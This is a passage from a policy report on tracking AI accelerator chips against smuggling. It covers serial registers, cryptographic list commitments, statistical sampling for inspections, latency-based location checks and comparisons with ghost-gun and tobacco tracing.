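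Avellar and Grunewald estimate that this method would cost under $1 million for developing the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia has confirmed that it is building such a system. A slow reply proves little, because an owner can delay the signal or send it by a longer route. Chips in boxes can't reply, so the method would help with "imported but not installed" only after somebody had switched the chips on.

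### Drugs, cigarettes and phones

Other industries already give serial numbers to far more items than the chip industry would have to. In the United States, the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires most packages of prescription medicine to carry a bar code containing a product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date. When a package changes hands, the seller sends the buyer an electronic record of it. The companies keep these records themselves, as American gun businesses do.

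Printing the numbers was easier than exchanging accurate data about them. Companies were supposed to trace individual packages electronically by November 2023. The Food and Drug Administration gave them another year and then granted further extensions, which for small pharmacies ran until November 2026. If the data are missing or wrong for one package in 1,000, somebody has to set aside and sort out a million of every billion packages.

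The European Union has had a tracing system for cigarettes since May 2019 and extended it to other tobacco products in 2024. Factories put a unique code on every pack, on the order of 20 billion a year, or 4,000 times the number of chips in the example. Companies report the packs' movements up to the last stop before the shop. They can scan one code on a carton or pallet instead of every pack, because the system records which packs are inside, just as a rack number would stand for 72 accelerators. National authorities can search the data in a central store. The EU tightened its rules in 2023, partly to improve the quality of the data. Packs from illegal factories never enter the system, so its data can't show how many there are.

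Every mobile phone has a 15-digit identity number, and makers sell more than a billion phones a year. An industry body, the GSMA, allocates the first eight digits to a phone model, and the maker adds six for the individual phone. The last is a check digit calculated from the other 14, which lets a computer detect any single mistyped digit. Adding a check digit to chip IDs could remove many of the 15,000 errors.

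The phone system also shows that issuing unique numbers doesn't ensure they stay unique. In 2020 police in the Indian city of Meerut found more than 13,500 phones with the same identity number. The police could discover this because a phone reports its number whenever it connects to a network. Most accelerators don't report to anybody outside the data center, so copied chip numbers would be harder to notice.

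Judging by these systems, five million chips looks like a manageable volume. Cost should also be less of an obstacle, since a system affordable for a pack of cigarettes costing a few euros should be affordable for an accelerator costing $23,000 or more. But the higher price also gives smugglers a much stronger reason to cheat on each item. The American drug system took more than a decade to introduce. If governments agree on one format early, a chip system should be quicker because it would involve far fewer companies.

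### Sealing the factory's list

Export and import lists can't reveal a chip that never officially crossed a border. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler check, in which governments compare a region's chip imports with the needs of its declared data centers. A large surplus would suggest a hidden data center. The paper notes that a country could evade this check by making its own chips or using older ones. Inspectors need a list of all existing chips to know how many are missing in total.

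The chip factory, or foundry, is the natural source of such a list. TSMC probably has one already, as nacicankaya argues. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of manufacturing secrets. nacicankaya worries that people with this kind of access could also tamper with production records, and an employee working for smugglers might be able to delete entries from the list.

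The proposed solution is for TSMC to publish a fingerprint of its list, called a Merkle root, while keeping the list secret. It relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length. Changing the data even slightly changes the hash completely, and nobody can practically work backwards from a hash or find two inputs that produce the same one. For a list of four chips, TSMC would calculate:

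h1 = Hash(chip 1), h2 = Hash(chip 2), h3 = Hash(chip 3), h4 = Hash(chip 4)

left = Hash(h1, h2), right = Hash(h3, h4)

root = Hash(left, right)

TSMC publishes only the root. If somebody later deletes or changes chip 3's record in the database, h3 changes, and so do the right-hand hash and the root. Anyone who recalculates the root from the altered database will see that it differs from the published one.

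TSMC could also prove that chip 3 was on the original list without revealing the others. It would give an inspector the chip's ID, h4 and the left-hand hash, and the inspector would calculate the root from these. The proof stays short even for a long list, because each additional hash doubles the number of chips the list can hold. Proving that one chip was on a list of five million would take 23 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

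ECIDs follow a predictable pattern, so an outsider could guess likely IDs and hash them until one matched h4. To prevent this, TSMC needs to add a secret random number to each ID before hashing it.

Under nacicankaya's proposal, TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips, without disclosing the size of the batch. This would cost almost nothing. Certificate Transparency, a website security system, already uses the same structure on a larger scale. It has recorded more than 2.5 billion of the certificates that browsers use to check websites, and Google's Chrome browser requires it. nacicankaya wants TSMC to start soon, because a root published before any dispute is more credible than one published during it.

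A Merkle root proves that nobody has changed the list since publication, but not that the list was complete when it was published. nacicankaya considers secret omissions a contrived danger, since TSMC would have had to make unlisted chips before governments took much interest in AI chips, without any insider reporting it. This is reasonable for chips that already exist, but once an international agreement limited chips, a government with influence over a foundry would have a better reason to keep some off the list. Inspectors could then visit the factory to check how many chips it produces, a method that Wasil and colleagues also discuss.

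The foundry's list contains dies, which are not yet accelerators. Some dies fail their tests, and some accelerators use two dies, so the packaging plant would have to report which dies went into each package and which it destroyed. Otherwise, a smuggler could explain a missing accelerator by saying that its dies had been faulty.

The rest of the chain could be protected in a similar way. nacicankaya cites a 2019 proposal by Zhang and Guin in which each company adds a digital signature to the chip's ID when it passes the chip on. A reseller that had signed for a chip could not later deny receiving it.

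### Comparing lists without revealing them

Companies may refuse to share complete lists because the lists reveal how much they sell and to whom. Replacing each serial number with its hash would not protect this information, because a seven-digit serial number has only ten million possible values. Anyone with a laptop could hash all of them in seconds and check which ones are on the list.

A better method, private set intersection, lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In one version, the exporter picks a secret number a and the importer picks a secret number b. They agree on a way to convert every chip ID into a number h, and then compare their lists in four steps:

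1. The exporter raises each of its numbers to the power a and sends the results to the importer.
2. The importer raises these to the power b and returns them in the same order.
3. The importer raises its own numbers to the power b and sends them in random order. The exporter raises these to the power a.
4. The exporter looks for results that appear in both sets.

A chip on both lists gives the same result because the order of the two powers doesn't matter:

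(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a

The calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number, which makes it very hard to reverse when the numbers are large. For example, suppose h = 3, a = 2, b = 3 and the prime number is 23. The exporter's value is 3² = 9, and raising it to the power b gives 9³ = 729, which leaves a remainder of 16. The importer's value is 3³ = 27, which leaves a remainder of 4, and raising that to the power a also gives 16. Real systems use far larger numbers, but an ordinary server could still process five million chips within hours.

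In the example of 10,000 accelerators, the exporter would learn that 600 of its serial numbers were missing from the importer's list. It would also learn how long the list was, unless the importer had padded it with dummy entries. It would not learn the serial numbers of the 600 older units or of anything the importer had bought from other suppliers.

The exporter could also cheat by adding guessed serial numbers to find out whether the importer had bought chips from a competitor. To prevent this, the importer could demand proof that each entry belonged to a chip the exporter had handled, such as the signatures companies add when they pass chips on. Neither measure stops an importer from listing chips it no longer has, because the calculation compares only what the two companies enter.

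## How many chips must inspectors check before the records can be believed?

The exporter's, importer's and data center's lists can match and still be wrong. Smugglers who control both the importer and the data center can copy the exporter's packing list into both sets of records. Honest lists can also go out of date. A data center may correctly record 10,000 accelerators in March, then sell 500 of them in April without telling anyone. Inspectors therefore have to check some of the physical accelerators, but they don't need to check many if they choose them at random.

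### The size of the sample

Suppose that a fraction f of the accelerators on a list is missing. One picked at random will be present with probability 1 − f, and n of them will all be present with probability (1 − f)^n. So:

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − f)^n

For a 95 percent chance, (1 − f)^n must fall to 0.05, which gives:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f)

If 1 percent of the recorded accelerators are missing, inspectors must check 299 randomly chosen records to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 0.1 percent are missing, they must check 2,995. Dividing 3 by the missing fraction gives nearly the same answers.

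The length of the list does not appear in this formula. It matters a little in practice, because inspectors would not check the same accelerator twice. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, give the exact formula for a sample without repeats. If k of the N accelerators on a list are missing:

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

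Here C(N, n) is the number of different samples of n accelerators that inspectors could draw from N. For a 95 percent chance, they would need these samples:

| Accelerators on the list | Checks if 1% are missing | Checks if 0.1% are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 294 | 2,588 |
| 100,000 | 298 | 2,950 |
| 5,000,000 | 299 | 2,994 |

In the earlier example, smugglers diverted 10,000 of five million accelerators, or 0.2 percent. Inspectors would need to check only 1,497 to have a 95 percent chance of finding a gap. If only one accelerator were missing, they would have to check 95 percent of the five million to have the same chance of finding it.

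Sampling therefore suits rules meant to stop large violations. Baker (2023) makes this argument for AI agreements in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, since training a leading model takes thousands of chips. Even if there were 2.5 billion AI chips, inspectors who checked about 580,000 a year, or one in 4,300, would have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation that used 10,000 chips.

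Some of the gaps will be clerical errors. If one list entry in 1,000 has such an error, a sample of 1,497 will include one or two, along with about three diverted accelerators.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every substitute they check. If they notice only half of them, they need twice as many checks. If they read only the stickers, they will miss replicas like those in the Super Micro case, however many stickers they read. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation as confirmation. This takes more time per chip, but a few hundred thorough checks give stronger evidence than thousands of sticker readings.

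### When one site has sold everything

Sampling from the whole list requires travel to many sites, so inspectors will be tempted to pick a few and check many accelerators at each. Suppose the five million accelerators are spread evenly across 500 data centers, with 10,000 in each. Inspectors choose ten data centers at random and check 150 accelerators at each, or 1,500 in total. If every data center has secretly sold 20 accelerators, the inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

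If a single data center has sold all 10,000 of its accelerators, inspectors will discover this only if they visit that site. If they visit 10 of 500 sites at random, the chance is 2 percent. To raise it to 95 percent, they would have to visit 475 sites, although checking one accelerator at each would be enough. Tips and risk assessments can improve the odds. For example, a site whose power supply is too small for its declared accelerators should be among the first visited.

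### When the operator can predict the sample

If an operator knows which 299 of its 10,000 accelerators the inspectors will ask to see, it can sell the other 9,701. The operator therefore shouldn't choose the sample or learn it before the inspection.

Karamuk and colleagues designed a way to prove that a sample was random. The list's owner first commits to it by registering hashes of all its entries with several independent servers. An unpredictable number from a public network, which produces a new one every three seconds, then determines the sample. Neither the owner nor the auditor controls that number, and anyone can check afterwards that the owner disclosed the right entries.

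Without further rules, the owner could still prepare several slightly different versions of the list and show only one whose sample contained no false entries. If ten of a list's 1,000 entries are false and inspectors check a sample of 100, Karamuk and colleagues calculate that five secret attempts would raise the owner's chance of escaping detection from 35 to 88 percent. Their system prevents this by accepting only one list under a name agreed in advance, which works as long as at least one of the required servers is honest.

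The method was designed for data. Chips would need an extra precaution because an operator can move them after the draw, so inspectors should already be on site when the random number appears. Baker also suggests requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period. Otherwise an operator could always claim to have shipped the requested chip the day before.

### Papers, visits and cameras

Avellar and Grunewald describe six ways to check where exported accelerators are. The ratings below for access and effectiveness are their judgments, not test results.

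| Method | Main cost | Access | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Staff time, much of which software could save | Not invasive | Low | Forged papers and hidden owners |
| On-site inspection | Travel and labor | Invasive | High | Replicas, and too few inspectors |
| Fixed cameras | Secure equipment at each site | Relatively invasive, for setup | Medium | Fake video |
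| Guided video tour | An auditor's time | Relatively invasive | Medium | Staged or fake video |
| Return of named chips | Shipping, storage and trained staff | Relatively invasive | High | Swapped labels and replicas |
| Response time | Chip software and a network of servers | Not invasive | High | Works only on chips that are running |

In the document checks described earlier, auditors compare the license, shipping papers and warehouse records for a random sample of accelerators. These checks are cheap, and a language model could do much of the reading, but Avellar and Grunewald expect them to suffice on their own only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

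Before an on-site inspection, the company sends its license, a list of serial numbers, a map of its racks, and its shipping and receiving records. On arrival, inspectors check the company representatives' credentials against those submitted in advance. They read the serial numbers of a random sample, test whether the equipment works, examine the labels for tampering, and take photographs that record the time and place. Even without a list, a visit can show that a building is too small for the accelerators it is supposed to contain.

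If each check takes ten minutes, 299 checks will take one inspector a little over a week, and 2,995 will take about three months. Baker's cost estimate also assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would lose about three days of computing to 299 checks. Reading identifiers through trusted software should disrupt the site much less, because most of the machines could stay closed.

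Fixed cameras can watch for chips being removed between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, already uses cameras in housings that reveal tampering. For data centers, Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras with a built-in cryptographic certificate, each placed in view of another camera. They worry most that an operator could replace the live picture with AI-generated video. Nuclear inspectors have a system that combines cameras with laser scanners, so a cheat would have to fool both at once.

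In a guided video tour, an employee carries a camera through the building and follows an auditor's instructions. The auditor may ask the employee to open a particular server or hold up a code, which makes it harder to pass off a recording as live video. This is useful at sites without fixed cameras, but the auditor still can't touch anything and might be fooled by convincing replicas.

### Asking for chips back

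Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS draw serial numbers at random from a register and order the owners to send those accelerators to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each one and return it. An owner that failed to deliver would face an investigation.

This solves the problem of the single empty data center, because BIS can draw from the whole list without sending anyone to 475 sites. Avellar and Grunewald think the burden would be small, since data centers already swap out faulty modules. That is plausible for a large fleet. In the example of five million accelerators, 1,497 returns would add about 7 percent to the 22,500 ordinary replacements each year. But a demand for 299 would be a noticeable burden at a site with 10,000 accelerators that replaces 45 a year. Removing one accelerator is also more disruptive in a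 rack such as the GB200 NVL72, where two accelerators share a board with a main processor.

The deadline may be too long. A flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes less than six hours, so an organized smuggler might be able to bring one module back within two days. Bringing back many modules at once and getting each through customs unnoticed would be much harder. BIS could require owners to use an established courier, whose records would show where each package was shipped from.

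A smuggler could also move the requested serial number to another accelerator, or send a replica. The receiving offices would therefore need secure storage and staff trained to test the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### How far away can a chip be?

In location checks by response time, a server at a known place, called a landmark, times an accelerator's signed reply. The earlier figure of 200 kilometers per millisecond for optical fiber is about two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space:

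speed in fiber ≈ 2/3 × 300,000 km per second = 200 km per millisecond

The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × time in milliseconds ÷ 2 = 100 km × time in milliseconds

Hainan, the nearest large part of China to Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometers away. A chip there would need at least about 20 milliseconds to reply to a landmark in Singapore over fiber. Radio waves travel at nearly the full speed of light, so a radio link could cut this to about 13 milliseconds. Even that would exceed the earlier limit of ten milliseconds, provided the secret key is still inside the chip.

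Most internet routes are slower than this bound. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) cites research in which all but 0.04 percent of measured paths stayed below four-ninths of the speed of light, or about 67 kilometers per millisecond of round trip. Inspectors should still use 100 kilometers per millisecond, because a smuggler could lease a faster and more direct cable. Indirect routes and busy equipment can cause false alarms by making a chip look farther away than it is, but they can't make a distant chip look close.

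Inspectors will want to allow extra time to avoid such false alarms, and smugglers can exploit that allowance. *5G CATS* (2026), which tests location checks over mobile networks, calculates that each extra millisecond lets an attacker be about 100 kilometers farther away by fiber. Honest replies over 5G took about 27 to 57 milliseconds. A 57-millisecond limit would allow a distance of 5,700 kilometers, which is more than the distance from Shanghai to Singapore (under 4,000 kilometers). The method therefore needs wired connections and landmarks close to the data centers.

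A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could put the key in a device near the landmark, and that device would answer in the chip's place while the chip ran in China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says existing chips are probably not secure enough against the most capable governments. Someone who took over a landmark could also falsify its measurements. The "high" effectiveness rating, which is supposed to cover state-backed smugglers, therefore seems generous.

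Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has since built the idea into its own software, Fleet Intelligence, an optional monitoring service for data centers. When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it stressed that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware or kill switches. The service is now free and generally available. According to Nvidia, the operator installs a program on its own servers, and the program sends Nvidia information about the GPUs. Attestation runs daily or on demand, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the H100 or H200.

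On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made location-tracking software compulsory for newer cloud companies outside the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software uses server data and communication delays to check whether GPUs are at their authorized locations. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, a small share of the several million accelerators that Nvidia makes each year. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks more widely.

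The owner of a smuggled accelerator has no reason to install the program. But if an accelerator is registered as installed in Malaysia and fails to respond when the rules require it to, inspectors have a reason to investigate. Response times could show inspectors which sites to visit, and the visits could cover accelerators that are boxed or switched off.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that inspectors verify the owners and locations of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction, using visits, hard-to-fake identifiers and perhaps cameras. Governments could exempt people who own only a few chips, because the aim is to stop anyone from secretly assembling thousands.

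Avellar and Grunewald also propose checking random samples, but their checks rely on documents and follow a chip only as far as the data center. They chose methods that BIS could introduce within about a year. Baker and colleagues have in mind an agreement between governments that would give inspectors much wider access.

This approach lets inspectors draw their sample from the factory's list. If a Malaysian importer leaves a rack of 72 accelerators off its records, an inspector who samples those records will never ask about it. The accelerators are still on the factory's list, though, and inspectors who draw one of them can trace it to the last company that admits to having had it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding that company responsible for the diversion, which would give every company a reason to get proof when it passes a chip on.

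The extra paperwork would be modest. If each of 1,497 sampled accelerators had passed through six companies, inspectors would need about 9,000 records. American gun businesses look up roughly that many records for traces every two working days. Accelerators sold before the system started would be harder to trace, since there may be no record of their early owners.

### From list to floor, and from floor to list

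A sample drawn from a site's own list can reveal missing accelerators but not extra ones. Suppose a data center lists 10,000 accelerators and has all of them, plus 600 smuggled ones. Inspectors could find every accelerator on the list without detecting the smuggled ones.

To find the 600 accelerators missing from the list, inspectors have to pick accelerators on the floor at random, read their identifiers and look for them on the list. The unrecorded accelerators make up 5.7 percent of the 10,600 in the building, so 52 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A different data center might list 10,000 accelerators but have only 9,400 of them. Inspectors there would have to pick entries from the list at random and look for those accelerators on the floor, and 49 checks would give the same chance of finding at least one missing.

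Baker proposes both inspections, calling the search for listed chips "diversion detection" and the search for unlisted ones "undeclared item" inspection. Either would catch the swap of 600 accelerators in the earlier example, because the swap left listed serial numbers missing and unlisted ones in their place.

If an employee leads the inspectors to a convenient row, they have only checked that row. To choose at random from the whole floor, they could number every rack position on the floor plan and draw from those numbers. They should also count the accelerators in each room, because a total above the recorded number shows that some are unrecorded, even before anyone has found which ones.

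An operator might hide unrecorded servers by moving them from a room inspectors have not yet checked to one they have. Baker proposes that inspectors watch the exits and examine whatever leaves. They would also check rooms that supposedly contain no chips, and compare the building with its declared plans in case it has a hidden room.

Baker cites 2,900 IAEA nuclear inspections a year and estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide, many of which had no advanced AI chips. An inspectorate of about the IAEA's size could probably have visited each relevant site at least once a year, though the number of data centers has grown since.

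### Sites that nobody declared

Inspectors could check every accelerator at every declared data center and still learn nothing about undeclared ones. The IAEA's early inspections in Iraq concentrated on declared nuclear facilities, and Avellar and Grunewald write that this contributed to its failure to detect the country's secret weapons program. Baker found four countries where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, Syria, North Korea and Iran, it had learned about the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies.

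A country that cheats will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues point out that the chance of detecting a violation is therefore roughly the chance of detecting it on that route. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of noticing missing accelerators at declared sites but only a 10 percent chance of finding a secret site, a country that can supply a secret site without taking any from declared sites has about a 10 percent chance of being caught, and more checks at declared sites would not raise it.

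Large data centers are visible to satellites and need a lot of power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers inspecting every aluminum smelter in case somebody has secretly converted one into a data center. But Baker and colleagues warn that such searches could miss underwater sites, or many small sites that train a model together. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to follow the chips from the factory. If 10,000 accelerators on the factory's list have gone to a secret site, inspectors won't find them at any declared site. Checking a sample of the list can then show that accelerators are missing, but not where they went.

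## What about guns and chips that were never marked or recorded?

Inspectors who sample a factory's list can only ask about chips that are on it. Police have a similar problem with privately made firearms, or ghost guns, which are made by someone other than a licensed manufacturer. These guns usually have no serial number to look up.

### Making a gun at home

American law treats a gun's frame or receiver as a firearm by itself. A company that makes one for sale needs a license and must give it a serial number. Some companies avoided these requirements by selling almost-finished receivers and leaving the buyer to drill the last holes. Others sold kits that included the remaining parts. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) describes a kit from Polymer80 that a buyer can turn into a working pistol in about 20 minutes with common tools. The companies argued that such products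 were not yet firearms, and sold them without serial numbers, sales records or background checks.

People can also make guns from raw materials, using a 3D printer for a plastic frame or a computer-controlled milling machine for a metal one. Wintemute (2021), in *Ghost guns*, priced a milling machine not much bigger than a desktop laser printer at $2,100. But kits and unfinished parts seem to account for most of the ghost guns used in crime. According to The Trace (2024), Polymer80 alone made more than 88 percent of the identifiable ghost guns that police recovered at crime scenes from 2017 to 2021. That figure probably overstates the company's share of all recovered ghost guns, since a printed gun often has no maker to identify.

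Police submitted 92,702 suspected privately made firearms for tracing from 2017 to 2023, according to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*. ATF can rarely trace them, but it counts them. They made up about 4 percent of all traced crime guns in those years, according to Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence*. The total includes conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. ATF gives separate yearly figures for these from 2019:

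| Year | All privately made firearms | Conversion devices | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | – | – |
| 2018 | 2,648 | – | – |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The total hardly changed in 2023, but without the conversion devices it fell by 11 percent. The real fall may be smaller, because another ATF table lists fewer of these devices for 2022 and 2023. Part of the earlier rise came from police learning to recognize and report such guns. ATF thinks police still recover many more than they submit.

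### The 2022 rule

In August 2022 an ATF rule took effect that treats a kit as a firearm if somebody can readily turn it into a working gun. The rule covers unfinished frames and receivers on the same principle. Companies that sell these products must get a license, add serial numbers, keep records and run background checks. The rule doesn't cover a plain casting or block of metal that nobody could yet identify as part of a gun. Federal law still lets people make guns for their own use, generally without numbering them.

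The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in March 2025, but only against the challengers' claim that the Gun Control Act of 1968 gave ATF no power over any kit or unfinished receiver. The Court rejected that claim because the act clearly covered some products, such as Polymer80's kit. It left open whether other kits might be too incomplete for the act to cover.

Opponents then won a constitutional challenge in August 2026, when Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, found that the rule violated the right to bear arms. He also found it too vague, because ATF weighs eight factors and a maker can't tell in advance when a piece of plastic becomes a firearm. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), his order protects only the company Defense Distributed and current and future members of the Second Amendment Foundation,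 a gun-rights group.

Four days later, an appeals court in San Francisco dismissed a lawsuit in which California and a gun-control group argued that the rule was too weak. *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords ‘ghost guns’ challenge* (Stempel, 2026) reports that they objected to ATF regulating unfinished receivers for AR-15-type rifles only if the seller included tools or guides for completing them, since buyers could get these separately. The judges did not decide whether this was a loophole, because they found that California and the group had not shown any harm from it.

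The rule therefore still applies to most sellers, and the Trump administration has defended it in court. But the Texas order may be easy to exploit, since it seems to protect anyone who joins the foundation.

A newer case could affect all American gun tracing. In *United States v. Deare*, decided on 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the Second Amendment covers gun sales. It told a lower court to reconsider a challenge to gun dealers' licensing and record-keeping duties. Those duties remain in force, but if courts struck them down, ATF could trace few guns.

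### Did serial numbers reduce recoveries?

The best evidence comes from California, where police recovered 37 percent fewer ghost guns in 2025 than in 2021 but only 2 percent fewer guns with serial numbers, according to the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention's *A Strategic Plan to Sustain California’s Record Progress Against Gun Violence* (2026). A general drop in crime should have reduced both by similar proportions. If criminals had replaced their ghost guns with serialized ones, recoveries of serialized guns should have risen.

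The federal rule's share of the fall is harder to determine, because California passed its own ghost gun laws and took sellers to court in the same period. Other cities had smaller falls between 2022 and 2023, from 436 to 400 in New York and from 575 to 526 in Philadelphia. The Trace also reports that Polymer80 had effectively closed by 2024, after lawsuits and the new rule damaged its business. Regulators could reduce the supply quickly because so much of it came from one company.

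They have less control over people who make guns from raw materials. The California office says that the ghost gun industry is now moving to products for 3D printing and milling. In the Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new 'ghost gun' bans won't stop the surge* (2026), a former head of ATF's Los Angeles division says he rarely came across fully printed guns, but another former ATF official is more worried about them.

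The rule also did nothing about most of the unmarked guns that people already owned. *Privately made firearm in the US* (Fletcher, Azrael and Miller, 2026) surveyed about 12,900 adults in December 2024 and estimated that Americans owned 10.1 million privately made firearms, 4.9 million of them without serial numbers. Among owners who had acquired their latest one in the previous two years, 69 percent said it had a number, compared with 54 percent of those who had acquired theirs earlier. This fits the purpose of the rule, but the two groups had only 40 and 91 people, and the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.14). The estimate of 10.1 million may be too high, because the question covered any gun "put together from parts", which could include rifles built around a numbered receiver.

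In parts of West Africa, unmarked guns often come from village blacksmiths, who make simple shotguns and pistols by hand. The region's small arms convention requires governments to regulate these gunsmiths and enter every one in a national register. A government that knows who the gunsmiths are can require them to mark their guns. Guns that stay unmarked count as illicit under the International Tracing Instrument.

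### Accelerators that never cross a border

A register based on export records would miss every accelerator that stays in the country where it was made or first sold. Some of these chips leave later. In the Houston case, prosecutors allege that smugglers obtained Nvidia processors partly by claiming the chips were for American customers. A register that began at the factory would cover such chips before anyone could divert them.

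Chinese-made accelerators pose a different problem. An international agreement limiting each country's computing power would require outsiders to know how many China makes, and their estimates differ even for Huawei. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. That implies a 2025 output of about 300,000 for that model alone.

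Some of the confusion comes from whether people count dies or finished accelerators. Bloomberg put Huawei's planned output for 2026 at up to 1.6 million dies across all its Ascend models. Each 910C contains two dies, so a reader who mistook dies for finished accelerators could overestimate the output by a factor of two.

Newer reports cover demand more than output. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the launch of its next training chip but admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese companies to take nearly all of China's market from Nvidia and AMD. But Chinese companies could reach a 90 percent share by making many chips or because very few foreign chips are sold in China.

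### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Some of Huawei's accelerators contain dies that TSMC made in Taiwan, although American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced production in 2020. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die. It matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the American government. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but the United States added it to the Entity List in January 2025.

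That March, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these dies. Each 910C accelerator uses two, so that would be enough for about a million, minus any that failed during packaging.

A complete list of TSMC's output would not have prevented this, because the dies were presumably already in TSMC's records under the name of a customer that was allowed to buy them. Sophgo allegedly acted like a straw buyer of guns. A duty to account for the dies after delivery might have exposed the scheme. A designer that has bought two million large dies should be able to name the plant that packaged them and the customers that bought the finished chips.

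BIS took a step in this direction in January 2025. It now presumes that an advanced die is for a controlled accelerator unless BIS trusts the designer or an approved company confirms that the finished chip has too few transistors to be one.

A bare die, like an unfinished receiver, is the essential part of a product that doesn't work yet, and whoever finishes it may be outside the control of the company that made it. Rules for accelerators should therefore apply to dies before they leave the foundry. Foundries test each die while it is still part of the wafer, so the rules could avoid the vagueness that Judge O'Connor criticized by requiring each die to be registered as soon as it passes that test.

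### Could somebody make accelerators in secret?

Advanced chips are much harder to make in secret than guns because of the equipment they require. A $2,100 machine can finish a receiver in a garage, but an advanced chip plant costs billions of dollars and needs machines that only a few companies can build. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML supplies all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret plant for frontier AI chips infeasible today and expect it to remain so in the coming years.

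Finishing a die is also much harder than drilling a receiver. A packaging plant has to join it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators depend on. Koopmanschap and Barten list only three producers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, but that list may no longer be complete. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese memory maker had reached volume production of high-bandwidth memory by November 2026, yet Huawei was shipping its own without naming the source. Outsiders may therefore be unable to limit or estimate Chinese accelerator output by counting the memory that those three companies sell.

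A more realistic danger than a secret plant is a known plant that makes more chips than it declares. Inspectors could estimate its output from the number of wafers it processes:

good chips = wafers × candidate dies per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of dies that work. The number of candidates depends mainly on the size of the die. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, a common approximation is:

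candidates ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The second term allows for incomplete dies around the edge. A standard wafer is 300 millimeters across, and the largest die that a current machine can print in one exposure is 858 square millimeters. This gives 82.4 − 22.8, or about 60 candidates. A plant that processes 10,000 wafers a month with a yield of 50 percent would then produce:

10,000 × 60 × 0.50 = 300,000 chips a month

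Inspectors can check the wafer count fairly well, since each wafer passes through hundreds of steps that the plant's machines log. Yield is harder to check, because it varies from month to month and companies keep it secret. If the true yield were 55 percent, the plant would produce 330,000 chips. Five points of uncertainty about the yield could therefore hide 30,000 chips a month, or 360,000 a year. The monthly figure alone is more than the number of privately made firearms that American police submitted for tracing in all of 2023.

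A miscount of the wafers would matter less. If the plant processed 5 percent more wafers than it declared, the extra 500 would yield 15,000 chips.

Inspectors could avoid relying on the declared yield by accounting for every die. The 10,000 wafers contain 600,000 dies, so a plant that reports 300,000 good ones should also have 300,000 bad ones. If the plant had to keep the rejects until inspectors had counted, tested and destroyed a sample, it couldn't easily pass off good dies as scrap. The test would need a precise definition of a bad die, because makers often switch off a faulty section and sell the rest as a slower chip, which may still be a useful accelerator.

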